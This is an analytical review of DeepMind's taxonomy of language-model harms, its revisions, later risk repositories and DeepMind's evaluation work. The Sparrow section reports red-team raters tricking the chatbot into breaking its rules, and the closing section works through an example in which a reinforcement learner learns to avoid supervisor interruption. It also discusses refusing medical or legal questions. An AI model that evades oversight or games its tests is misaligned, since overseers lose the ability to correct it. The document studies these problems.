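Treating leaks of private and sensitive information together makes sense, because a model gives away a memorised phone number and a memorised trade secret in the same way. But the merger put a predicted risk under a heading for observed ones. The evidence for leaks now includes Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, which gave out working API keys (the codes that let one program use another). The 2022 version then suggests that language models may one day piece together a military strategy from scattered data, which nobody had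 seen happen. It also drops another example from 2021, a truthful answer about methods of suicide, which had no obvious place under the new headings because it didn't involve anything private.

Merging unethical advice into material harm is harder to defend. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to hide his savings from his wife before a divorce, and it gives him accurate instructions. The advice harms his wife, who never used the chatbot. Both versions put such advice under misinformation, where it fits poorly, but the 2021 version at least had a separate heading for it, which the 2022 version lacks.

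The split is an improvement because invading a user's privacy and changing her behavior are different harms that need different remedies. A rule against storing personal data might help if a chatbot coaxes a user into revealing her salary, but it would not stop the chatbot from talking her into an expensive subscription.

The heading on malicious code no longer includes "weapons", and the text no longer mentions code for autonomous weapons. The paper's summary table still includes "weaponisation", so the cuts may reflect limited space more than a change of view.

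### What counts as observed

The 2022 version also changed what the labels mean. A risk counted as observed only if researchers had found evidence of it in language models, whereas before it only had to be well documented. Under this stricter test, unequal access became an anticipated risk, because the evidence for it had been a general argument about who can use new technology.

Disinformation moved the other way, from anticipated to observed. The text cites three works in support: a study of machine-written fake news by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, a report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, and news coverage of the student whose GPT-3 blog post topped Hacker News. Weidinger and colleagues had already cited all three in 2021, when they called the risk anticipated. The summary table adds one newer paper, by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, on "spinning" language models for propaganda.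 The new label therefore seems to reflect a change in judgement more than a change in evidence. "Observed" is fair if it means that a model can write convincing propaganda, but these works don't show that anyone had used one to run a successful campaign.

Weidinger and colleagues did not apply the new test evenly. Stereotypes from an implied gender still count as observed, although the evidence still comes mainly from voice assistants. Environmental harm from *operating* models also counts as observed, but they say that most of the evidence on energy use is about *training*, which they exclude from their scope. Their emissions figures are also for training, which produced 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for Gopher, DeepMind's own large language model, and an estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3. The Gopher figure equals about 300 passenger round trips between London and New York. Weidinger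 and colleagues expect the larger effects to come from applications built on language models and from changes in how people behave, both of which are harder to measure.

The summary table lists evidence found in large language models for three risks that the text calls anticipated: malicious code, unequal access and the exploitation of users' trust. It also puts the evidence on malicious code under human-computer interaction, which looks like a mistake.

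These inconsistencies matter because the label "observed" or "anticipated" now decides how much attention a risk gets. The paper discusses the harm, evidence and remedies for each observed risk, but deliberately treats anticipated risks in less detail. Fraud therefore gets one paragraph and no remedies of its own, while the female voice of an assistant gets a full entry. This is odd for an exercise in foresight, because risks that have not yet appeared should be the easiest to prevent.

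The 2022 paper does not explain any of the changes to the list. It cites the 2021 report only once, on the separate question of who should decide how well a model must perform.

The 2022 paper removes at least one mistake by dropping the argument about always choosing the likeliest word, which included a misreported study of Twitter's image cropping.

### The new passages on remedies

The remedies act at different stages. To reduce hate speech, for instance, a developer can filter the training text, train the model further on cleaner text, steer the model's choice of words, filter its output or change the prompt. To deal with exclusionary norms, a developer can train the model further on a small set of chosen answers to sensitive questions. The chosen answer to a question about what makes a person beautiful might say that beauty is subjective instead of describing a conventional ideal.

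In their summary table, Weidinger and colleagues suggest retrieval in three of the six areas, to address outdated norms, false statements and energy use. A retrieval system searches a separate collection of text for passages relevant to a user's question and uses them to write the answer. If a country elects a new president, the developer can replace a page in the collection without retraining the model. A model that can look things up also may not need to be as large, so it could use less energy.

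Retrieval moves part of the problem into the collection of texts that the model searches. Somebody still has to choose those texts, and a page containing a false claim or a home address can do harm when the model retrieves it. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the classification, had also worked on one of the retrieval systems it cites. DeepMind researchers were partly recommending techniques that their own company was developing, though this doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

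Some of the remedies are much weaker. The main suggestions for countering disinformation are to limit access to models and monitor their use. Another option considered is software that detects machine-written text. Zellers and colleagues found that the best detector of text from their model, Grover, was Grover itself, which is of limited help against a propagandist who uses another model. Even a perfect detector could not distinguish a satirist from a propagandist if both used the same software. A company would need to know the writer's intention, and trying to find that out could invade the writer's privacy.

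One suggestion is that models should not answer medical or legal questions. This would prevent bad advice but also withhold good advice. The classification leaves out benefits, so developers can't use it to compare the harm prevented with the benefit lost.

### Who drew up the list?

The two versions describe the method differently. The 2021 version puts the literature first and the authors' own experience second. The 2022 version says the work began with "horizon-scanning" workshops (structured attempts to spot problems early) and discussions among DeepMind researchers, followed by a literature review to understand the risks better and check for gaps.

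Both accounts could be true of a project that lasted most of a year, but the order matters because people who start with a list and then read the literature will easily find support for what is on the list. They are less likely to notice a risk that none of them had thought of. The paper also doesn't say how many workshops there were, who attended or how the group decided which risks to include, so an outsider could not repeat the process.

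All twenty-three authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also listed a university. They acknowledged that the classification would need "more expertise and perspectives", and suggested case studies and interviews as further methods. They wrote that remedies work better when developers design them with the communities that understand the risks.

These caveats treat the narrow authorship as a gap in knowledge that more consultation could fill. A conflict of interest is a different problem, because a company may understand a danger well and still prefer not to list it. Neither version lists competition between AI companies that leads them to release unsafe systems, or governments' failure to regulate them. DeepMind was one of the competitors, though there is an innocent explanation for the omissions, since both versions cover only the harms of operating a model. However, the authors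 chose that scope.

The list includes addictive products, the extraction of private information from users, job losses and the displacement of paid writers. A company could profit from all of these, so their inclusion counts against a cynical reading of the list.

### What should a developer fix first?

The 2022 paper aims to support responsible decisions and to break the risks into "smaller, actionable pieces". But neither version ranks the risks by severity or likelihood, and a developer with a limited budget needs some idea of both.

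A harm that has not yet been observed can be more urgent than one that has. Suppose a company can afford to fix only one problem next year. Its assistant's submissive female voice is certain to do harm that the company values at £1 million. There is also a 1 per cent chance that a criminal will use its model to write malware that does £500 million of damage. The expected loss from the malware is $0.01\times 500=5$, or £5 million, so the company should deal with that first, but a manager who took "observed" to mean "urgent" would fix the voice instead.

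Such numbers would arguably have been guesses. In 2022 nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of such an attack, and there is no agreed way to weigh a demeaning stereotype against a hospital's computer failure. The 2022 paper also argues that what counts as "safe enough" depends on the use, with stricter standards where more is at stake. (The corresponding heading in 2021 was about when a model is "fair enough".) Still, the paper could have offered a rough scale without numbers, for instance by separating harms that a company can reverse from those it can't.

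Leon Derczynski and colleagues proposed a more practical format in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023). Each card documents one risk, including how it could lead to harm, where it belongs in existing classifications, and examples of prompts and outputs that show it. A team then selects the cards that are relevant to its product. This partly makes up for the generality of a list written before anyone knows where the model will be used, but the cards build on classifications like DeepMind's rather than replacing them.

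### Causes mixed with effects

The six areas use different principles to divide the risks. "Malicious uses" groups harms by what the user intended, "misinformation" by what is wrong with the text, and "human-computer interaction" by the kind of product. One event can therefore belong in several areas. If a fraudster's chatbot poses as a bank clerk and persuades a pensioner to reveal her account number, the case involves fraud, exploitation of trust and loss of private information.

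The taxonomy distinguishes misinformation from disinformation entirely by intention. The same false claim about a vaccine is misinformation if a user asked an innocent question, and disinformation if a propagandist requested it. A company that sorted its incidents into the six areas would often have to guess what its users intended, and two employees might well produce different totals.

Overlap between the areas causes more trouble when people use them to count incidents or divide up responsibility than when they use them to stimulate thought. A reader who reads about the same scam twice loses only a little time, but a security team and a privacy team might each assume that the pensioner's case belonged to the other.

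*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby and colleagues, sorts harms by effect more consistently. It derives five kinds from a review of computing research: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. The pensioner's loss would be an interpersonal harm whatever method the fraudster used. But a developer who wants to prevent that loss also needs to know the method, and DeepMind's areas help more with that.

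### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most thorough reuse of the 2022 paper is a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Slattery and colleagues set out to combine every broad classification of AI risks into one scheme. They searched the literature in April 2024, found 17,288 records and included 43 documents. Experts and the public have since suggested more documents. The March 2026 version, published in *Patterns*, contains 1,725 risks and categories of risk from 74 documents.

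The researchers used best-fit framework synthesis, which starts with an existing classification. They chose the 2022 paper because it and related papers were among the most cited in their review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and its authors had revised them over several publications. One researcher tried to place 100 risks from the database in DeepMind's categories. The team looked for common themes among those that did not fit, changed the categories and tried again with another 100. The same researcher then coded the remaining 577, and the team made its last changes.

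The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and five subdomains within the original areas. Matching the current 24 subdomains with the headings of the 2022 paper gives roughly this picture:

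| Domain in the repository | Subdomains with a counterpart in the 2022 paper | Subdomains without one |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance | None |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | None |
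| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | Competitive dynamics; governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | None | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

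The 2022 paper covers 13 of the 24 subdomains, compared with an average of 8 for the documents in the database. This comparison is biased in the paper's favor, because the researchers built the scheme from its categories. Calling the taxonomy "comprehensive" was still too strong, because it covered nothing in the seventh domain, which more than three quarters of the documents covered at least in part.

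Part of this gap was deliberate, because Weidinger and colleagues had excluded long-term dangers from advanced AI, which account for much of the seventh domain. But the domain also includes ordinary unreliability and the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions, which were already problems in 2022. They discussed both, treating poor robustness as a cause of other harms and better explanation as a way to find them. Neither had its own category because they were mostly classifying harms to people, and an unexplained decision is not always harmful in itself.

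The repository also restored two subjects that DeepMind had once given more prominence: weapons and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. "Weapons" again appears in a heading, beside cyberattacks. DeepMind's ethics unit included multi-agent risks among its questions in 2017, but neither of the company's classifications gave them a heading. Slattery and colleagues found them in only 7 per cent of the documents they reviewed.

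Six of the seven domains therefore descend from DeepMind's six areas. That is impressive uptake but weak evidence that these are the best categories. Slattery and colleagues chose this starting framework partly because it was popular, and they acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens" on everything that follows. Another classification might have led to different domains. They also decided which documents to include. They received money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which they say had no role in the research.

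The team built a second classification to separate causes from effects, based on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the outcome was intended, and whether they occur before or after deployment, with "other" as a third option in each category. The false claim about a vaccine could then still be classified by subject, with intention recorded separately.

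The separation is incomplete because the list of domains still includes "malicious actors and misuse", inherited from DeepMind. The researchers classed between 68 and 77 per cent of the risks in each of that domain's subdomains as intentional human acts, compared with 2 per cent for false or misleading information. Anyone who knows that a risk is in the malicious domain can therefore usually guess its cause, which the second classification was supposed to record separately. The new domain has a similar overlap, since a model's ability to help with a cyberattack belongs under dangerous capabilities, while the use of that ability belongs under malicious actors.

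DeepMind's decision to leave out the harms of training was typical of the field. In the second classification, only 13 per cent of the risks that the researchers could classify arise before deployment, compared with 62 per cent after it. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide dangers that arise during development.

The repository shares the other main weakness of DeepMind's taxonomy, as it doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. An expert who reviewed it suggested adding both because policymakers would want them, but the researchers left this for future work. They also haven't tested whether people outside the team would put the same risk in the same category. A single researcher chose the category in most cases, and any risk that belonged in several domains went into the one that seemed most relevant.

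## How were the listed risks measured in real models?

The 2021 report and the 2022 paper described harms that language models might cause, but laboratories had few good tests for finding those harms in a particular model. Neither version settled who should decide what result would make a model "safe enough" to release.

DeepMind researchers published four studies on testing between September 2021 and September 2022, and a survey of the field in October 2023. The models in the four studies are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The studies are more useful for showing what can go wrong when researchers try to measure a concept like "toxicity" numerically.

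### Filtering out toxic text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a model less toxic and then checked what else had changed. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a program that Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed for moderating online comments. It scores each text from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that people would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, so a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5.

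Their model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the web text from which a list of about 400 words had already excluded many pages. They tried three remedies, separately and together:

- They removed training documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents.
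- They filtered the output with a second classifier. The program generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that scored below 0.01. If none did, it used the lowest-scoring.
- They steered the model while it was writing, by nudging its internal state towards text that a small classifier predicted would not be toxic.

The main test, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of 100,000 openings from English web text. The model continues each opening 25 times, and the test measures how often at least one continuation scores above 0.5 for toxicity.

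| Remedy | After a toxic opening | After a non-toxic opening | With no opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| The same, plus output filter | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| All three remedies | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The first row makes the model look more toxic than it is because the row shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being toxic, that chance would be $1-0.977^{25}$, or about 44 per cent.

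Human raters also found the treated models less toxic. But after strong treatment, most of the continuations that the program rated as very likely to be toxic did not seem toxic to people. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that the program scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Words like this appear unusually often in the toxic comments used to train classifiers, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

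The same program had chosen which training documents to remove. Filtering at 0.05 made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters, and predictions worsened most for text by and about marginalised groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414 per token. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. The original model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but among the ethnic groups tested, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans.

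The pattern was similar for dialect. The original model had a loss of 5.53 per token on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Since $e^{5.53-4.77}\approx2.1$, the model typically gave the right next token less than half as much probability in the first group as in the second. Filtering widened this gap. Only 0.07 per cent of the documents in the corpus were in African-American English.

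Xu, Pathak and colleagues, researchers at two American universities, had reported the same kind of harm a few months earlier in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They blamed accidental correlations in the data used to train programs to recognize toxicity. Welbl and colleagues likewise thought less biased classifiers might avoid some of the harm, so the trade-off between reducing toxicity and treating people fairly may not be permanent.

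A small change in loss does not prove that a filter is fair. Suppose that a program keeps generating texts until one passes its filter, and let $p(x)$ be the original probability of a text $x$ and $a(x)$ the chance that the filter accepts it. The new probability is $q(x)=a(x)p(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the share of all texts that the filter accepts. Since $Z$ can't exceed 1, $q(x)$ is at least $a(x)p(x)$. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

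$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln a(x)$$

If a filter accepts only 1 in 100 texts about women, and each text is 100 tokens long, the loss rises by at most 0.046. That is tiny compared with a loss of about 3.4, even though women would have almost disappeared from the output. Welbl and colleagues concluded that a large gap in loss can demonstrate bias, but that a model may still be biased when the gap is small.

### Gopher

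DeepMind described its language model Gopher in the same month that it published the 2021 report. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae and colleagues (2021) tested how readily the model produced toxic text, how well it recognised such text, whether it wrote differently about different groups, and how well it modelled their dialects. They ran the tests on models of several sizes to see how the problems changed with scale.

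All four tests belong to the first of the taxonomy's six areas, and their results depended heavily on details of the method. To test for gender bias, the researchers measured how the model associated occupations with words for men and women. The measured bias varied with the choice of words, such as "female" or "girl", so a company that used only one of them could report a better or worse result for the same model.

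Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret because writers often leave the majority unnamed. People write "gay marriage" much more often than "straight marriage" because they usually call the latter just "marriage". A model that assigns a higher probability to "gay marriage" accurately reflects how people write, so the comparison reveals little about prejudice.

Rae and colleagues knew their tests had faults. They used common measures, which they did not present as best practice, to draw attention to the need for better ones.

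### What should a good test specify?

The Gopher experience led to a paper on test design. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, asked people who design benchmarks (standard tests that allow researchers to compare models) to be explicit about six things:

- *The harm.* "Bias" and "toxicity" are too vague by themselves, and a designer should state what real effect on people the score is meant to estimate.
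- *The kind of unfairness.* A model can depict a group in a demeaning way (representational harm), contribute to an unfair distribution of jobs or loans (allocational harm), or simply work less well for some people.
- *One output or many.* A slur does harm in a single sentence, while some stereotypes appear only across many outputs.
- *The context.* This includes the surrounding text, the product and the society in which people use it. "They should all be killed" sounds violent until the previous sentence shows that it refers to faulty computer experiments.
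- *Who is harmed.* It could be the person described, the reader, the person who seems to have written the text, or society as a whole.
- *The groups compared.* A list of offensive names for ethnic groups may pick out a variety of potato, while missing the coded phrases that bigots use instead.

Rauh and colleagues applied these questions to 17 existing benchmarks. Only four looked for harm in single outputs, most used short texts, and all were in English. None measured allocational harm. A benchmark could show that a model writes less enthusiastic job references for women, for instance, but finding out whether women then miss out on jobs would require studying how employers respond to the references.

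They also examined the Perspective API, on which many of the tests relied. Its developers had designed it to detect comments that might make readers leave a discussion, but most of the benchmarks were meant to measure harm to the people a text describes. A polite essay arguing that immigrants are unfit for skilled work might not drive readers away but could still harm immigrants. The program had also been trained on comments from sites such as the New York Times and Wikipedia, so there was little reason to trust its scores on a long piece of fiction.

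Rauh and colleagues left the frequency and severity of harm out of their six characteristics, as the taxonomy had.

### Sparrow's rules

Sparrow was a chatbot that answered factual questions, built on a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it to follow 23 written rules, as they describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow is a clear example of DeepMind using the taxonomy to build something, and Weidinger and several of her co-authors worked on the chatbot.

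To write rules for Sparrow, the researchers took candidate risks from three of the taxonomy's areas: discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. They also consulted narrower published definitions of harmful language and, for the rules on legal, medical and financial advice, a lawyer at the company. Among other things, the rules barred Sparrow from making threats, using stereotypes or claiming to have feelings. Each rule was short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

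The researchers trained Sparrow using two kinds of human judgement. In one task, raters saw several possible replies and chose the best. In the other, they received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained separate programs, called reward models, to predict each kind of judgement. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a high score, to make Sparrow's replies more popular with raters and less likely to break a rule. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept Sparrow from settling on a single high-scoring reply. The strongest version of Sparrow also drafted eight replies to each message, half of them using results from Google Search, and used the reward models' scores to select one.

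Specific rules made the raters more consistent. When two people judged whether a conversation had broken any of the specific rules on harm, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a single general rule against harmful statements, it was 0.37. But raters using the general rule looked for any kind of harm in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of these contained a harm that no specific rule covered. All of these harms fell under information hazards or misinformation in the taxonomy, which made the taxonomy a useful check on the narrower list of rules.

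Raters who tried to make the model break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations, which was a respectable result for a model in 2022. This figure counts each conversation as one attempt. If attempts were independent, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.92^{10}$, or about 57 per cent.

The average also hides some failures. Training did not make Sparrow harder to trick into breaking the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions (small slights against members of a group). Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons. Sparrow could often find a web page that seemed to support a medical answer or a stereotype. The raters who chose the best replies had often never worked on the rules, and may have rewarded replies that broke them. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules to protect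 the raters' well-being, which may have left Sparrow's users less protected.

#### What happened to bias

Sparrow followed its rules better than the model it came from, but became somewhat more biased. One measure compares the number of answers that reinforce a stereotype, $R$, with the number that go against it, $C$:

$$s=\frac{R-C}{R+C}$$

A model that always reinforces the stereotype scores 1, and one that reinforces it half the time scores 0. On Winogender, a test in which the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. This means the number of answers that reinforce the stereotype rose from about 53 in 100 to 55.

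The other increase came on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some of its questions are deliberately ambiguous. For instance, a question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers, without giving any evidence, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. On these ambiguous questions, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

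Much of this seems to have happened because Sparrow answered "I don't know" less often. On ambiguous questions, the score is effectively $R-C$ divided by the total number of questions, including those the model abstains on. If a model answers 25 questions out of 100, with 15 answers reinforcing the stereotype and 10 going against it, its score is 0.05. If it then answers 50 questions, with 30 reinforcing the stereotype and 20 going against it, the score doubles to 0.10, even though the share of its answers that reinforce the stereotype is still 60%.

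The rules could not have prevented this bias, because raters applied them to one conversation at a time and bias of this kind shows only across many. Glaese and colleagues deserve credit for testing for it and publishing the unfavourable result. They also said the rules would need substantial expansion before anyone used Sparrow in the real world.

### Three layers of testing

The four studies mostly examined what a model writes. If harm depends on who reads the text and where, as the taxonomy assumes, that leaves out much of the problem. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing at three layers:

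- *Capability*: what the system can do, and what its training data and other parts contain.
- *Human interaction*: what happens to the people who use it, and whether it works equally well for all of them.
- *Systemic impact*: what widespread use does to institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers once tended to check each part of a system for faults and judge the whole system by those checks combined. This works less well when software and people can interact in many ways, because an accident may happen even though no part has failed. A lab can work on all three layers at once and can start before a model is finished, for example by studying the economic effects of a comparable older technology.

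### One harm through all three layers

The 2023 paper uses misinformation in general as its example. The method is easier to understand with a narrower one, such as a chatbot that tells parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine.

At the capability layer, doctors would write questions with known answers and mark the chatbot's replies. They would also note how believable each error was, because a parent will probably ignore an absurd dose but may follow one only three times too high. This kind of test can miss rare errors. If the chatbot gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong, there is about a 61 per cent chance ($0.999^{500}$) that a test of 500 questions will find no errors.

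Testing at the human interaction layer requires parents as participants. Researchers might give one group the chatbot and another only the leaflet from the medicine box, then ask both how much medicine they would give an imaginary child. This would show whether people notice a mistake, and whether tired or trusting parents notice it less often. Researchers could also test a remedy such as a warning label. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some false content can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. A warning on doubtful doses might therefore make a wrong dose without a warning more dangerous.

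Finally, suppose that parents ask ten million such questions a month. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 wrong doses. At this layer, a health authority would want to know whether poisonings had increased, parents had stopped phoning a nurse, and the wrong doses had spread to websites that other people consult. It could release the chatbot in some regions first and compare them with the rest. Researchers had already made a similar comparison of the use of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, in places with different access to an AI system.

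Each layer can change the conclusion drawn from the previous one. A chatbot that does well in the doctors' test may still do harm if parents misread its answers. One that does badly may still reduce poisonings if most parents previously guessed. Comparing regions counts benefits as well as harms, while the taxonomy leaves out benefits. However, the evidence comes late, and poisonings can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

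### Which tests were missing?

Before looking for existing tests, Weidinger and colleagues revised the taxonomy to cover images, sound and video as well as text. The revised version still had six areas.

| Area in the 2022 paper | Area in 2023 | Examples of what the new version includes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity | Violent or hateful images |
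| Information hazards | Information and safety | Instructions for making something dangerous |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | People dismissing genuine recordings as fakes |
| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Defamation with faked sound or video |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | Using a person's likeness or work without consent |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | Exploiting the people who label data |

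The last two rows matter most. The fifth area no longer depends on conversation with a chatbot, so it can cover people who have never used the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a faked video. The sixth includes the data workers whom the 2021 report left out.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant test known to them and their reviewers by 10 October 2023. They counted a test only if someone had applied it to a system that generates text, images, sound or video. Three quarters of the tests covered text, four tests covered sound, and none covered video. Few tests covered information and safety, human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Most tests evaluated systems only at the capability layer.

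Of the areas for which they gave a number, representation had the most tests, with 83, but 60 of those covered only text, and 17 per cent dealt with links between gender and occupation. The focus on gender and occupation is partly historical. Winogender and a similar test called Winobias originally measured whether software could work out whom a pronoun referred to. They were easy to reuse, so they became common tests of bias, and people who built tests for image generators then looked at gender and occupation too. Google also reused Gopher's prompts to test a later model, PaLM 2, for toxicity in several languages, although Rae and colleagues had been careful not to recommend their methods as best practice.

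The survey drew on what its authors and their colleagues knew, and they did not claim to have found every test. An area with many tests may still be poorly covered, because the tests may all repeat one narrow question. The absence of any test is more informative, because then nobody can have measured the risk.

### Who decides what is "safe enough"?

Weidinger and colleagues also addressed the question that the two earlier versions had left open, arguing that a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair discussion that includes the people affected. As in the 2022 paper, the threshold may vary with the product. The 2018 citizens' jury had wanted something similar but went further by asking for legal rights.

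The researchers also proposed dividing the testing. Developers would be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build products for testing with users, and governments and other outsiders for studying the effects on society. This division matches each group's expertise, but it gives the hardest and slowest tests to the people with the least access to the system. For example, a health ministry can count poisonings, but it can't tell how many parents consulted a chatbot unless the company shares that information. The researchers recognised that companies often hold data that such studies need.

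Their advice on independence was stricter. They wanted outside evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers, because a developer who sees a test repeatedly will tend to improve the score whether or not the system becomes safer. (This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They also wanted bad results to be able to delay or stop a release. All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, but their recommendations were for the field and did not commit the company to anything.

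### How much of the taxonomy can a laboratory test before release?

In March 2025, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues from several organisations still considered the available tests inadequate. They wrote in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that common benchmarks often have doubtful validity and that custom-made tests rarely work on a large scale. They drew three lessons from the testing of vehicles, aircraft and medicines: measurements should reflect performance in real use, researchers should keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and shared norms for testing. The paper's authors included Margaret Mitchell, of the "stochastic parrots" paper, and a researcher at Anthropic, a rival of Google DeepMind, so the criticism had support well beyond the laboratory that produced the taxonomy.

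In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues examined the problem of validity further. They argued that evaluating these systems is a measurement task like those in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to define an abstract idea before measuring it. Debating the definition first also lets people without technical training take part. The three layers also remained in use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between human raters, presents them as a framework for safety testing.

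Some of the listed risks are much easier to test in advance than others. The 20 risks in the 2022 paper divide roughly as follows, though a few could go in more than one row.

| What a test mainly needs | Risks |
|---|---|
| The model and its output | Stereotypes; exclusionary norms; hate speech; lower performance for some groups; leaking sensitive information; inferring it; false information; malicious code; stereotypes from an implied gender or ethnicity |
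| People using the model or reading its output | Material harm from poor information; disinformation; fraud; overreliance; exploiting trust to obtain private information; manipulation |
| Use on a large scale | Surveillance and censorship; environmental harm; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access |

A laboratory can test for the nine risks in the first row before release. Each DeepMind study of a particular model dealt mainly with risks of this kind. Company reports published with major models up to 2023, including Google's on PaLM 2, also concentrated on capabilities. The six risks in the second row require experiments with people, which are slower and more expensive but still possible before release. For the five in the last row, a laboratory can forecast effects or measure the energy used per answer, but the full effects appear only once many people use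 the system.

The October 2023 survey is too old to show how many of these tests laboratories run in 2026, especially for sound and video. Even with better tests before release, a system would still need monitoring afterwards. A company can report excellent results on all nine risks in the first row without measuring the other eleven.

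## How did this approach differ from alignment research?

Nine months before the 2021 report came out, DeepMind published *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), an alignment paper on how a system that acts only by producing text could do something its designers didn't want. Four of its six authors also worked on both versions of the classification.

Both versions of the classification left long-term risks from advanced AI to other authors. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues recommend *Alignment of Language Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, among other works on those risks. That description is slightly misleading, because the paper covers existing systems as well as more capable ones that nobody had built. Earlier research on "oracles", such as the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, assumed a machine at least as intelligent as a person. Kenton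 and colleagues dropped that assumption so that they could discuss both.

They also listed seven issues they were leaving to others. Six of these appear as risks in the classification: malicious use, misunderstanding of a system's output, misplaced trust, unequal benefits, worse performance for some groups, and job losses. The seventh was the difficulty of deciding what an ideal answer would be, and who has the right to decide.

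### When designers ask for the wrong thing

Kenton and colleagues were mainly concerned with misspecification, a gap between what a designer intends and what they build. For example, a company that wants helpful answers may reward its chatbot for answers that people rate highly, because it has no direct measure of helpfulness.

The gap can arise in the data, as when a model learns the prejudices and mistakes in web text that nobody could afford to check. It can also arise in the training procedure, even if the data are fine. Kenton and colleagues cite a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong about systems that people sometimes interrupt. It concerns two standard methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target:

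$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward the system just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Q-learning assumes the best available action comes next, while SARSA uses the action that actually came next, even if a human supervisor forced it.

Suppose a customer service chatbot earns 10 points for investigating a complaint thoroughly, but a supervisor interrupts half of these investigations and takes over, in which case the chatbot earns nothing. A standard reply earns 7 points and is never interrupted. If later rewards count in full, Q-learning values the investigation at 10 and chooses it. SARSA values it at 5 on average, so it learns to give the standard reply and, in effect, to avoid its supervisor. A designer who chose SARSA without thinking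 about interruptions would get a chatbot that evades oversight, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

The last kind of misspecification concerns situations that never came up in training. When a tester asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered as though the question made sense. Another user found that GPT-3 handled some nonsense questions better, though not reliably, when given a few examples of how to respond to them.

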